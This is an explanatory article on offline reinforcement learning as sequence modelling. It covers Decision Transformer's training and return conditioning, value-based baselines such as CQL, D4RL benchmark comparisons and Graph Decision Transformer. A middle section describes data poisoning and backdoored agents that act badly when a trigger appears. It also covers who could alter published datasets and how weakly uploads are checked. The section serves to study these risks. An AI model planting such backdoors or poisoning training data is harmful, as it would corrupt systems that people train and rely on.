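# Decision Transformer and Decision Diffuser: Offline Reinforcement Learning by Sequence Modelling, and Its Exposure to Poisoned Data

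## The basic terms: offline reinforcement learning, sequence models and poisoned data

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible. Normally it learns by trial and error, acting, receiving a reward and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and does not act in its environment until training is over. This is most appealing where trials are dangerous or expensive. A half-trained program should not treat patients, for example, but an agent can learn from the records hospitals already hold of what doctors did and how the patients fared.

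Since 2021 some researchers have treated offline reinforcement learning as sequence modelling, predicting what comes next in a sequence as a language model predicts the next word. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer (the network design behind most language models) on recorded episodes labelled with the reward that followed, then used it to generate actions associated with a high total reward. Graph Decision Transformer is a later variant with a different architecture. In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) applied the same idea to a diffusion model, which generates output by removing noise, and named the result Decision Diffuser.

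These models learn how to act only from the dataset, so anyone who can alter the dataset can alter their behaviour. Researchers in this field routinely train on data that other people collected and posted online.

### A hopping robot as a Markov decision process

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is a standard test problem. Its state is eleven numbers that give its height, joint angles and velocities. An action is three numbers, one torque for each joint. After each action, the simulator computes the next state and a reward. The reward increases with the robot's forward speed and includes a bonus for staying upright.

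A Markov decision process is the formal version of such a description. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) write it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* as a tuple $(S, A, T, d_0, r, \gamma)$: the possible states, the possible actions, the probabilities $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ of each next state, the distribution of starting states, the reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state.

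A trajectory is one recorded episode, a sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its return is the sum of the rewards. Suppose Hopper earns 3, 3 and 1 and then falls over, which ends the episode. The return is 7, or 6.51 with a discount factor of 0.9 (3 + 2.7 + 0.81). The return-to-go at a step is the undiscounted sum of rewards from that step onwards, so at the second step it is 4. Decision Transformer uses the return-to-go as its label. Reinforcement learning aims to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

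In the offline setting the agent has only a dataset $D$ of transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever chose those actions. It may be an older controller, a half-trained agent, a person with a joystick or some mixture of these, and which it was is often unknown. Levine and colleagues point out two limits of this setting. First, if no recorded episode reaches a region of high reward, the learner may be unable to discover it. Second, to do better than the data, the new policy has to act differently from the data, so it must rely on guesses about what untried actions would lead to.

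### Learning values from a fixed dataset

The standard way to improve on recorded behaviour is to learn how good each action is. The optimal Q-function, $Q^*(s,a)$, is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. With an accurate Q-function, Hopper could simply apply the torques with the highest value in every state. Temporal-difference learning fits a neural network $Q_\theta$ to the transitions by minimising this loss, as Ajay and colleagues write it:

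$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \in D}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

The last term is the network's current estimate of the recorded action's value. The other two terms form the target, which is the recorded reward plus the network's own estimate of the best return achievable from the next state. Training an estimate on another estimate is called bootstrapping. Over many updates, it passes information about a reward back to earlier steps, so a bad landing gets a low value because of the fall that came after it.

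The maximum causes trouble because it is taken over all actions, including ones that never occur in the data. Suppose the best recorded torque in some state is worth 10, and ten untried torques are each really worth 8. The network has no data on those ten in that state, so its estimates are off by up to 5 in either direction, and the highest will typically be about 12. The maximum selects that estimate, so 12 goes into the target for the previous state, and the error spreads from there. An agent that learns by acting would try the torque, find that it was worth 8, and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it, so the error remains.

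In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) called this extrapolation error and measured its effect on Hopper. In one experiment, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same stream of data, but only one of them collected that data by acting. The other did much worse in every trial. An offline agent given a million transitions from an expert also failed to learn. It soon chose actions the expert would not take, and its value estimates diverged. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, in which the return rose early in training and then collapsed. Larger datasets did not generally prevent this.

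One remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so that the target rarely involves an untried action. Fujimoto and colleagues trained a generative model to propose actions resembling those in the data, then used the Q-function to choose among them. Such policy constraints also limit how much the learned policy can improve, to a degree that depends on how "close" is defined. Levine and colleagues consider data from a policy that acts uniformly at random. Every action appears in that data, so taking the maximum over actions carries little risk, but requiring the new policy to match the old probabilities would make it nearly random too. A looser rule that only requires it to choose actions found in the data would avoid this problem.

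Value pessimism leaves the policy alone and lowers the estimates instead. The best-known version is Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), by Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. To half the usual squared temporal-difference error they add a penalty:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \hat{\pi}_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

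Here $\mu$ is a distribution over actions to which the current Q-function assigns high values, $\hat{\pi}_\beta$ is the behaviour policy as estimated from the data, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Minimising the penalty lowers the values of these high-valued actions and raises the values of recorded ones. The two effects roughly cancel for a high-valued action that is common in the data, but a high-valued action that nobody took loses value. Kumar and colleagues prove that when $\mu$ matches the policy under evaluation and $\alpha$ is large enough, the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. This guarantee covers the average over the policy's actions, so estimates for single actions can still be too high. The necessary $\alpha$ shrinks as the data grows.

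Too much pessimism can also make a method overlook good actions. Kim and Oh (2026) address this problem in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They replace the one-step target with one that spans several recorded steps, which brings the estimates closer to the value of the behaviour policy, and they report clear gains over one-step methods.

### Imitation, with the outcome attached

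Behaviour cloning does not estimate values. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to predict the recorded action from the state. Because it doesn't bootstrap, it avoids runaway estimates.

It has a weakness of its own, because one mistake can put Hopper into a posture missing from the training data, where the measured error rate no longer applies and more mistakes follow. Levine and colleagues express this as a bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the network's error rate on states like those in the training data, and $H$ the length of an episode. Even if every recorded action is optimal, the best available upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$. For an episode of 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that allows about 1,000 mistakes, or one at every step. If the training data also included correct actions for the postures the robot itself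 gets into, the bound would improve to $H\epsilon$, or about one mistake.

Ajay and colleagues write that Decision Diffuser faces no risk of distribution shift because it learns by maximum likelihood, that is, by fitting the recorded data. This is a fair description of training, which never has to evaluate an untried action, but it doesn't establish which states the robot will reach once it is running.

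The more obvious defect of cloning is that it ignores reward. If half the recorded hops end in a fall, the clone learns from the falls as readily as from the successes. A small change to the training set-up addresses this: give the network the outcome as an additional input. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) puts the loss in one line,

$$L_\pi = \lVert a - \pi(s, r) \rVert^2$$

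where $r$ is the reward that the action earned or, in tasks with many steps, the return. Imagine two recorded attempts from nearly the same crouch. A violent push led to a fall and a return of 200, and a measured push led to a return of 3,000. Plain cloning with a squared error would settle on something between the two pushes. With the outcome as an input, the network can learn that one push goes with 200 and the other with 3,000, and at run time the user enters 3,000.

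Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, called this scheme upside-down reinforcement learning. Standard methods predict reward, whereas this one takes reward as part of the input, in a command of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The training examples are built in hindsight. Between any two moments in a past episode, the agent collected a certain reward in a certain time, so those two numbers can serve as a command that it carried out. An episode of 1,000 steps yields about half a million such examples. The user can then command more reward than any past episode achieved and rely on the network to generalise. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments. Schmidhuber, one of their co-authors, reports that a pilot version beat traditional algorithms on certain hard problems.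 The agent in that scheme kept acting and adding to its own training set, so an overambitious command could at least produce new evidence, which an offline model cannot collect.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021) introduced the Trajectory Transformer, a sequence model that treats a whole trajectory like a sentence. *Bootstrapped Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how each timestep is split into one discrete token for each number in the state and the action, then one for the reward and one for the return-to-go. For Hopper, that makes sixteen tokens per timestep. The model learns to predict each token from those before it. To choose actions, it uses a form of beam search, which extends several candidate sequences at once and drops the weaker ones, favouring those with higher total reward. Decision Transformer, also from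 2021, omits the search and takes the desired return as an input.

Both models rest on causal self-attention. For every token $i$ the network computes three vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ (no relation to the values above). The output for token $i$ is a weighted average of value vectors,

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\langle q_i, k_j \rangle}}{\sum_{j' \le i} e^{\langle q_i, k_{j'} \rangle}}$$

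so a token contributes more the better its key matches the query. The restriction to $j \le i$ is the causal part: a prediction can draw on the past and never on the future. In this way the choice of a torque can depend directly on a stumble fifteen steps earlier, provided that the stumble still lies within the context length, the number of recent timesteps the model receives.

### The D4RL benchmark

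Most published comparisons of these methods use D4RL (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets and simulators for testing offline algorithms on the same data. An algorithm trains on a dataset, and the simulator then measures the return of the resulting policy. The most common robots are Hopper, HalfCheetah and the two-legged Walker2d, and three kinds of dataset for them matter most here.

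| Dataset | Source of the behaviour | Size in timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| medium | A partly trained agent, whose training Fu and colleagues stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | Everything that agent experienced on its way to the medium level | 200,920 (Hopper), 101,000 (HalfCheetah), 100,930 (Walker2d) |
| medium-expert | Equal parts suboptimal and expert behaviour | 2 million |

Scores follow the formula

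$$100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

so that 0 is a policy that acts at random and 100 is an expert. If random actions earned 20 and the expert 3,220, a return of 1,620 would score 50. By Chen and colleagues' description, the medium policy reaches about a third of the expert's score.

How much a method can gain by using reward depends on the mixture of good and bad behaviour in the data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, Chen and colleagues list behaviour cloning at 43.1 and CQL at 44.4. On the replay data, which is full of early failures, cloning drops to 4.3 while CQL scores 46.2. This pattern doesn't hold on Walker2d's replay data, where cloning scores 36.9 and CQL 26.7. The comparison is also a little loose, because Chen and colleagues ran the cloning themselves but took the CQL figures from the original CQL paper.

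D4RL also has mazes that test stitching, the ability to combine parts of different trajectories. If one recorded episode goes from A to B and another from B to C, a good learner should be able to get from A to C. Temporal-difference learning has a mechanism for this, because it uses the value of B, learned from the second episode, in the training targets for the first. Imitating whole trajectories provides no equally obvious mechanism for stitching.

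Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their D4RL tasks do not test randomness in the environment in any depth. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, still call D4RL the default benchmark, but it also depends on simulator software that nobody maintains anymore. Their Minari library offers regenerated versions of many D4RL tasks and a new set of locomotion data. Scores on the new locomotion data are not comparable with the old ones, because the expert that defines a score of 100 is stronger, by a factor of 1.34 on HalfCheetah and 1.49 on Walker2d.

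### Kinds of interference, and who can alter a dataset

Random corruption is accidental damage to data, such as when a loose sensor on the robot adds noise to the recorded states or a logging fault attaches a reward to the wrong step. In data poisoning, someone deliberately alters training data to change what a model learns, and can choose the entries where a change does the most harm.

If poisoned data simply makes a robot fall over, the developers will probably notice in their first test. A backdoor avoids this by leaving the agent's normal behaviour intact. *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a study of backdoors in offline reinforcement learning, describes an agent that performs normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input, and then acts badly. In one example, the trigger is a white square covering 1% of a driving agent's camera image. For the attack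 to work, somebody has to alter the training data and somebody has to show the agent the trigger later.

Two other forms of interference leave the training data untouched. An attacker can change a trained model's stored weights, which can also plant a backdoor. Or the attacker can perturb the model's inputs at run time without changing the model, for instance by adding small errors to Hopper's joint readings as it moves. A trigger also appears at run time, but it works only because training has already tied a response to it. Inspecting a dataset can therefore uncover poisoning, but not altered weights or falsified sensor readings.

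The poisoning rate, the usual measure of how much an attacker has changed, is the share of the training data that is altered. Gong and colleagues count transitions (single experiences) rather than whole trajectories. The distinction matters for a model that reads twenty timesteps at once. If 10% of transitions are altered and scattered at random, about 88% of twenty-step windows contain at least one, but if the altered transitions fill whole episodes, only about 10% of windows do. The number of altered transitions also depends on the size of the dataset. Ten percent of Walker2d's medium-replay set is about 10,000 transitions, while 10% of its medium-expert set is 200,000.

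Gong and colleagues say such changes could come from the people who provide a dataset, those who maintain it, or anyone else who can alter a copy and publish it. None of them needs access to the simulator or the victim's training run.

Publishing a dataset has meanwhile become very easy. With Minari, one command uploads it to the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository for models and data, and three widely available training libraries can load Minari datasets directly. Younis and colleagues require only an identifier and the episode and step counts, which the software fills in. The author's name, the algorithm that produced the behaviour and a link to the code that generated the data are optional. The software also computes reward statistics for each episode, but it uses the uploaded rewards, so the statistics would match falsified rewards as well as true ones.

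Minari can store random seeds, software versions and the specification of the environment, a feature its developers built for reproducibility rather than security. The datasets that the project itself hosts also have public generation scripts. Someone with these materials and the original policy could check a dataset by rerunning the collection and comparing the result with the download. This works for behaviour that a policy generated in simulation, but not for logs from a real robot or for D4RL's 25 human demonstrations per task with a simulated hand.

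## Decision Transformer: what it is trained on and how it chooses actions

Decision Transformer extends outcome-conditioned imitation from single actions to whole sequences. Like behaviour cloning, it never estimates the value of an untried action, so it avoids the runaway value estimates that temporal-difference learning can produce.

### From a recorded episode to a sequence of tokens

A reward comes after the action that produced it, so it can't help choose that action, and it covers only one step. Chen and colleagues replace it with the return-to-go, $\hat R_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, where $T$ is the final timestep, and place it before the state and action. The sequence therefore lists the return-to-go, state and action, in that order, for each timestep of the episode.

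In a three-step episode with rewards 1, 0 and 2, the returns-to-go are 3, 2 and 2, and the sequence is $(3, s_1, a_1, 2, s_2, a_2, 2, s_3, a_3)$.

Computing these labels requires the complete episode, but the network trains on short windows of it. *Decision Titan* (2026), an extension of the model aimed at long-term memory, says this is for efficiency. The window is $K = 20$ timesteps for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. The labels inside a window still count every reward up to the end of the episode, so the reward for the last landing of a 1,000-step Hopper run counts towards the label on its first hop. Altering a reward therefore changes the label on that step and every earlier one.

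Each timestep has three tokens, so $K$ timesteps take $3K$ tokens, or 60 for the robot tasks, where $K$ is 20. The Trajectory Transformer gives every number its own token, so it would use 320 tokens for 20 timesteps of Hopper.

A transformer works on vectors of one fixed size, whereas Hopper's return-to-go is a single number, its state eleven and its action three. So the model has three learned linear layers, one for each kind of token, and each of them turns its input into a vector of 128 numbers. For Atari video games, where the state is a stack of screen images, a small image-processing network takes the place of the linear layer for states. The model then adds a learned vector $e_t$ for the timestep:

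$$x^R_t = E_R(\hat R_t) + e_t, \qquad x^s_t = E_s(s_t) + e_t, \qquad x^a_t = E_a(a_t) + e_t$$

Decision Transformer gives the three tokens of a timestep the same position, whereas language models usually give every token its own. It counts timesteps from the start of the episode, which matters because the same return-to-go can mean very different things at different times. If Hopper earns about 3 points a step, a return-to-go of 290 at step 5 means that it will fall soon, while the same value at step 905 of a 1,000-step episode means that it will hop steadily to the end.

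The sequence also encodes the past rewards. In the example, the label drops from 3 to 2 after the first step, so the first reward must have been 1. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that this makes the older labels redundant. A window of returns-to-go holds the same information as the latest one, which is the only one that concerns just future rewards, plus the rewards already received. In the standard formal model, those past rewards add nothing to what past observations and actions reveal about the present state. The same group qualifies this in a later paper, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), noting that a sudden jump in reward can mark an event that the recorded states leave out.

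### Training

The tokens go into a causal transformer of the GPT type. For the robots it is small, with three layers and one attention head per layer. The model's prediction of $a_t$ comes from the output at the state token $s_t$. Because of the causal mask, the network has the current return-to-go, the current state and everything earlier in the window at that point, but not the action itself. The three-step episode gives these training examples:

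| Output position | Available input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | $3, s_1$ | $a_1$ |
| $s_2$ | $3, s_1, a_1, 2, s_2$ | $a_2$ |
| $s_3$ | $3, s_1, a_1, 2, s_2, a_2, 2, s_3$ | $a_3$ |

One pass through the network yields all three predictions.

The original paper is inconsistent about where the action is predicted. Its text places the prediction at the state token, but its pseudocode takes the output at the action token. Followed literally, the pseudocode would let the network copy the action from its own input and reach zero loss without learning anything useful. The PyTorch library's version of the model by Chen and colleagues follows the text, and a comment in the code gives the reason for the token order, which is that states predict actions.

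For continuous actions such as torques, the loss is the squared error, averaged over the window:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \left\lVert a_t - f_\theta(\hat R_{1:t},\, s_{1:t},\, a_{1:t-1}) \right\rVert^2$$

If the three recorded torques were 0.5, −0.2 and 0.9 and the network predicted 0.4, 0.0 and 0.6, the squared errors would be 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09, and the loss would be their mean, about 0.047. For discrete actions such as joystick moves, the loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the recorded move. The network could also learn to predict the next state or return-to-go, but Chen and colleagues found this did not improve its performance.

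The loss contains no reward, so the model is trained to predict a clumsy push from an episode that ended in a fall just as much as a perfect one. The label in the input distinguishes them. Where the label and the history don't separate two actions, training with squared error pulls the prediction towards their average. If two techniques both earn 3 from the same state, one with a torque of −1 and the other with +1, the best prediction from the label and state alone is 0, which may not correspond to any technique. Earlier timesteps can help because they may show which technique the episode has been using.

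### Acting on a target return

At run time there is no recorded future from which to compute a return-to-go, so the user supplies the first one. Suppose the user requests 3 in the example task. The model receives $(3, s_1)$ and outputs an action. The environment returns a reward of 1 and the state $s_2$. The program subtracts the reward from the target, which leaves 2, and the model receives $(3, s_1, a_1, 2, s_2)$. The next action earns 0, so the target stays at 2. The third earns 2, the target falls to 0, and the episode ends. In general,

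$$\hat R_{t+1} = \hat R_t - r_t$$

and the program discards everything older than $K$ timesteps. The loop depends on a reward signal during use, which an ordinary trained policy does not need.

This rollout earned the same rewards as the training episode, so its labels matched too. Now suppose the first action earns 0. The target remains 3, and the model must choose its next action from $(3, s_1, a_1, 3, s_2)$, where the training episode had a label of 2 before $s_2$. Unless another recorded episode earned 3 from a state like $s_2$, the network is extrapolating. Exceeding the target also produces unfamiliar labels. A run that earns 5 against a target of 3 ends with a label of −2, which can't occur in training data whose rewards are all zero or more. The past actions in the window also come from the model instead of the dataset, so its mistakes become part of its input.

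The user must enter a target return, and the method provides no rule for choosing it. Chen and colleagues used 3,600 for Hopper, 5,000 for Walker2d and 6,000 for HalfCheetah, regardless of the dataset's quality. In the Atari games Breakout and Pong they requested about the best return found in the data, and in Qbert and Seaquest about five times the best. In *Beyond Autoregressive RTG*, Wang and colleagues say that the starting value is usually set above the theoretical maximum, and that a target that is too high or too low hurts performance. A user can find a good target by trying several in the environment, but an offline method is supposed to work without such trials.

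### Shortest paths from random walks

To show that the scheme can do more than copy, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph, then used it to find short routes. The graph had 20 nodes joined by one-way links, and the training data consisted of 1,000 walks of ten steps each. The state was the current node, and the action was the node to move to next. Each step taken before reaching the goal node earned a reward of −1, so the return-to-go was minus the number of steps left.

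One random walk might take six steps to reach the goal from a given node, while another might take three from the same node. The hindsight label on the move from that node is −6 for the first walk and −3 for the second, so a model that receives −3 as its input should choose the second walk's move.

The model was not given the length of the shortest path, so in this experiment, unlike the others, it predicted the returns-to-go as well as the actions. At each node it produced a probability for every possible path length, and Chen and colleagues multiplied that by a preference for short paths. With walks of at most $T$ steps, the preference for length $k$ was proportional to $(T + 1 - k)^{10}$. For $T = 10$, this gives a path of three steps about 110 times the weight of a path of six, but a length that the model predicts to be virtually impossible from that node still gets almost no probability.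 The model then chose its action based on the resulting return.

The generated paths were nearly as short as the shortest possible ones. Most of them may already have been in the data, since a random walk can contain a shortest path as one of its segments. Chen and colleagues found that 15.8% of the generated paths were not part of any training walk, so the model must have assembled them from pieces. This is stitching, but the conditions were very favourable. The data contained 10,000 moves on a graph of only 20 nodes, every move had a predictable result, and the model generated its own realistic targets. The benchmark experiments instead used a fixed target set by the user, and later studies found stitching to be a weakness of the method.

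### The 2021 benchmark results

On the nine D4RL datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, Chen and colleagues reported an average score of 74.7 for Decision Transformer and 63.9 for CQL. (Both averages exclude Reacher, a simpler arm-control task that they added.) This lead was largely an artefact of mismatched datasets, though it helped make the model famous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) pointed out that the CQL scores came from an older version of the datasets, on which scores are generally lower. The table compares the 2021 figures with CQL's scores on the newer version, which Decision Transformer had used. The last column shows scores for plain behaviour cloning on the best tenth of the data.

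| Dataset (average of three robots) | Decision Transformer | CQL, older data | CQL, same data | Cloning the best 10%, same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium | 61.4 | 60.5 | 58.3 | 58.1 |
| medium-replay | 62.0 | 40.5 | 72.6 | 59.7 |
| medium-expert | 100.8 | 90.7 | 101.9 | 104.3 |
| all nine | 74.7 | 63.9 | 77.6 | 74.0 |

On equal data, CQL is three points ahead, and most of its improvement is on the replay datasets. On Walker2d's replay data, CQL had scored 26.7 and oddly lost to plain cloning, but it scores 77.2 on the newer version and no longer loses. Training took 960 minutes for Decision Transformer, 80 for CQL and 10 for cloning. The time comparison is somewhat unfair, because *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* ran the original Decision Transformer code against faster rewrites of the other methods.

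The Atari experiments tested the model on images and with little data. For each of four games, Chen and colleagues used 500,000 transitions, 1% of the experience that a learning agent had gathered. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional human player. The table also includes two variants, discussed below.

| Game | Decision Transformer | Same, context length 1 | CQL | Cloning all data | Cloning the best 10% |
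|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 73.9 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 13.6 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 2.5 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

Decision Transformer was competitive with CQL in three games, although all methods did very badly at Seaquest, and its Breakout score varied widely between training runs (a standard deviation of 97.5 over three runs). It failed in Qbert, scoring about the same as cloning with no return label, while CQL matched a professional player. The cause is unclear. The target of five times the best recorded return is a likely reason, but the same multiple did no visible harm in Seaquest.

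The context length was 50 timesteps in Pong and 30 in the other games. When Chen and colleagues cut it to 1, so that the model received only the current return-to-go and state, the Pong score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 and the Breakout score fell by almost three quarters. This surprised them, because each Atari state already contains several consecutive frames, which usually show which way the ball is moving. They think a longer history helps because the dataset mixes the behaviour of many policies, from beginner to competent, and the history lets the network identify which one it is imitating.

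Such an advantage should depend on the data. Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) found in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that performance on Atari peaked at a context length of 64, but that a context longer than 1 brought no benefit on D4RL. The long context, which is the part of the design that most resembles a language model, therefore seems to contribute little for the simulated robots.

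### Rewards that arrive late

Return labels have a more convincing advantage when the reward comes long after the action that led to it. Chen and colleagues tested this in Key-to-Door, a grid world where the agent starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and ends in a room with a door. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the door, but only if it picked up the key. All the training data came from random actions.

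With 10,000 random episodes, Decision Transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time and CQL 13.3%. With 1,000 episodes, the rates were 71.8% and 13.1%. Temporal-difference learning has to propagate the value of reaching the door back through the empty room one step at a time, whereas the return-to-go labels the key-collecting action with a 1 directly. Behaviour cloning on only the successful episodes did just as well as Decision Transformer, with 95.1% success from 10,000 episodes and 69.9% from 1,000, so the labels were enough to solve the problem without a transformer.

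Chen and colleagues also trained a version that predicted the return during the episode. Its estimated chance of success changed when the agent picked up the key or passed it by, and its attention concentrated on the key and the door. So the network can learn which events matter for the outcome, even though the ordinary version doesn't have to predict the return.

In another experiment, they moved all of each episode's reward in the Hopper datasets to the last timestep, leaving the states and actions unchanged. On the medium-expert data, CQL's score fell from 111.0 to 9.0, while Decision Transformer's went from 107.6 to 107.3. Decision Transformer lost more on the medium data, dropping from 67.6 to 60.7. Bhargava and colleagues repeated the test on all nine datasets, with five training runs each. Decision Transformer's average fell from 77.5 to 76.6, and CQL's fell from 83.6 to 40.8. They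 caution that delaying reward this way may break the Markov assumption on which CQL relies, since the final reward depends on the whole episode and not just on the last state and action.

When the reward comes only at the end of an episode, every timestep carries the same label, the episode's total return. The only reward information Decision Transformer has is therefore how good the whole episode was. The same information would be enough to sort the episodes and discard the bad ones.

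### Comparison with cloning the best episodes

Chen and colleagues raised this possibility themselves and tested it with percentile behaviour cloning, which ranks episodes by return, keeps the top X% of the data, and trains a cloning network on it without any return input. When X is 100, this is plain behaviour cloning. Lowering X leaves fewer examples, from episodes with higher returns.

The Decision Transformer paper compares the methods on the medium and medium-replay data for four tasks, including Reacher. Decision Transformer averaged 56.1, and cloning the best 10% of the data averaged 56.7. Cloning the best 25% gave 52.7, the best 40% gave 49.4, and all of it gave 39.5. CQL averaged 43.5, still using its scores from the older datasets. The eight scores behind Decision Transformer's reported 56.1 in fact average 54.9, which widens cloning's narrow lead.

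The results behind this average vary widely. On Hopper's replay data Decision Transformer scored 82.7 against 70.6, but on Reacher's it scored 18.0 against 33.1. Choosing the percentage is also hard, because its effect depends on the dataset. Anything from 10% to 40% gave a score of about 41 on HalfCheetah's replay data, but going from 10% to 40% on Hopper's cut the score from 70.6 to 31.0.

On Atari, by contrast, cloning the best 10% scored far below Decision Transformer in Breakout (28.5 against 267.5) and Pong (2.5 against 106.1). In all four games, cloning the best 10% also did worse than cloning everything. A tenth of the Atari data is only 50,000 transitions, probably too few for a network that has to learn to interpret images as well as to play. Badly played episodes still contain information about how a game works, such as how the ball bounces in Pong. Chen and colleagues conclude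 that when data is scarce, Decision Transformer gains from training on every episode, including those far below the return it will later receive as its target.

Their results suggest that a high target makes the model imitate, roughly, the higher-return part of the data, while the rest still helps train the network. Bhargava and colleagues tested this by adding D4RL episodes to the training set in order of return, best first. Plain behaviour cloning peaked early, then got much worse as they added poorer episodes. Decision Transformer needed about 20% of the data to reach its best score, compared with about 5% for CQL, but adding more poor episodes never made it worse.

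Another experiment isolated the effect of the label by comparing the same transformer trained with and without it, at a context length of 1, on simulated robot-arm tasks. On data from partly trained agents, where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the label raised the success rate from 48.7% to 92.8% for moving a can and from 77.9% to 96.0% for lifting a cube. On demonstrations by a skilled human operator, the label made almost no difference because every demonstration had the same one.

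The transformer itself is less important on the robot benchmarks. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) used a plain network with two hidden layers that received only the current state and the average reward still to come. On the same nine D4RL datasets it averaged 71.7, three points below Decision Transformer. It needed careful tuning, and the best versions were larger than most networks in this field. The larger size makes sense, because a network that takes a return as input has to represent bad behaviour as well as good.

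Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, retested Decision Transformer in the delayed-reward setting, where the case for it had looked strongest. Cloning the best 10% of episodes with a small network averaged 78.2 on the nine datasets, against 75.4 for Decision Transformer, and scored higher on seven of them. It also trained about three times faster. The gap in scores is well within the variation between training runs, so it is safer to conclude that cloning is no worse than that it is better. When they trained Decision Transformer on only the best 10% of episodes, its average dropped to 72.9. This fits the view that it learns something from the poor episodes, though the variation is large here too.

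*Decision Transformer Interpretability*, a forum post, examines a one-layer Decision Transformer trained on a simple grid task. It describes several distinct behaviours that appear under particular combinations of return-to-go and observation, and it traces some of them to specific parts of the network. Depending on the observation, changing the return-to-go can therefore switch the model between behaviours, which is different from setting its performance to any desired level.

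Chen and colleagues found that the return Decision Transformer achieved closely matched the return they requested over a wide range in HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Pong. In Seaquest, the model could exceed the best episode in its data. But when Emmons and colleagues varied the target for their two-layer network on Walker2d's medium-expert data, a target of 100 led to a score of about 70 and a target of 110 led to about 105, with no scores in between. The results probably differ because of the data. Chen and colleagues' robot experiments used replay datasets, which contain examples to imitate at most levels of return. The medium-expert data has only two levels, and the network reproduced one or the other.

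## Graph Decision Transformer and other changes to the architecture

Decision Transformer uses a network taken almost unchanged from language modelling, and several groups have since tried to adapt it better to decision problems. *Graph Decision Transformer* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) begins with three criticisms of the original.

One complaint about Decision Transformer is that it treats states and actions alike. An agent chooses its actions, but the next state also depends on the outside world. A model that handles both as one stream of tokens may credit its actions for good results that had other causes, which makes it too optimistic. Another complaint is that the network ignores the Markov structure of the data and has to learn from scratch which of its 60 tokens matter to each other. A third is that it compresses a whole Atari screen into one vector before the transformer receives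 it, which can lose details such as the exact position of a ball.

### A graph of dependencies

Graph Decision Transformer uses the same tokens as Decision Transformer but treats them as nodes in a graph. A directed edge joins two nodes when the later one depends on the earlier one.

| Node | Edges come from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| $a_t$ | $\hat R_t$, $s_t$ | The model chooses an action from the return-to-go and the state |
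| $s_t$ | $s_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$ | The previous action changes the previous state into this one |
| $\hat R_t$ | $\hat R_{t-1}$, $s_{t-1}$, $a_{t-1}$ | The label falls by the last reward, which depends on the last state and action |

In the first two steps of the earlier example, the returns-to-go were 3 and 2, so the six nodes are $3, s_1, a_1, 2, s_2, a_2$. Edges run from 3 and $s_1$ to $a_1$, from $s_1$ and $a_1$ to $s_2$, from 3, $s_1$ and $a_1$ to the return-to-go 2, and from 2 and $s_2$ to $a_2$. Nine of the fifteen possible pairs of nodes therefore have an edge. There is no edge from $a_1$ to $a_2$, because the first action should affect the second only through the new state and the new return-to-go.

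Hu and colleagues call this a causal graph, but they based it on the definition of a Markov decision process rather than inferring it from data. The edge from return-to-go to action describes how the model acts at run time. In the recorded episode, the influence ran the other way, since the action came first and helped produce the rewards summed in the return-to-go.

### Attention that takes the edges into account

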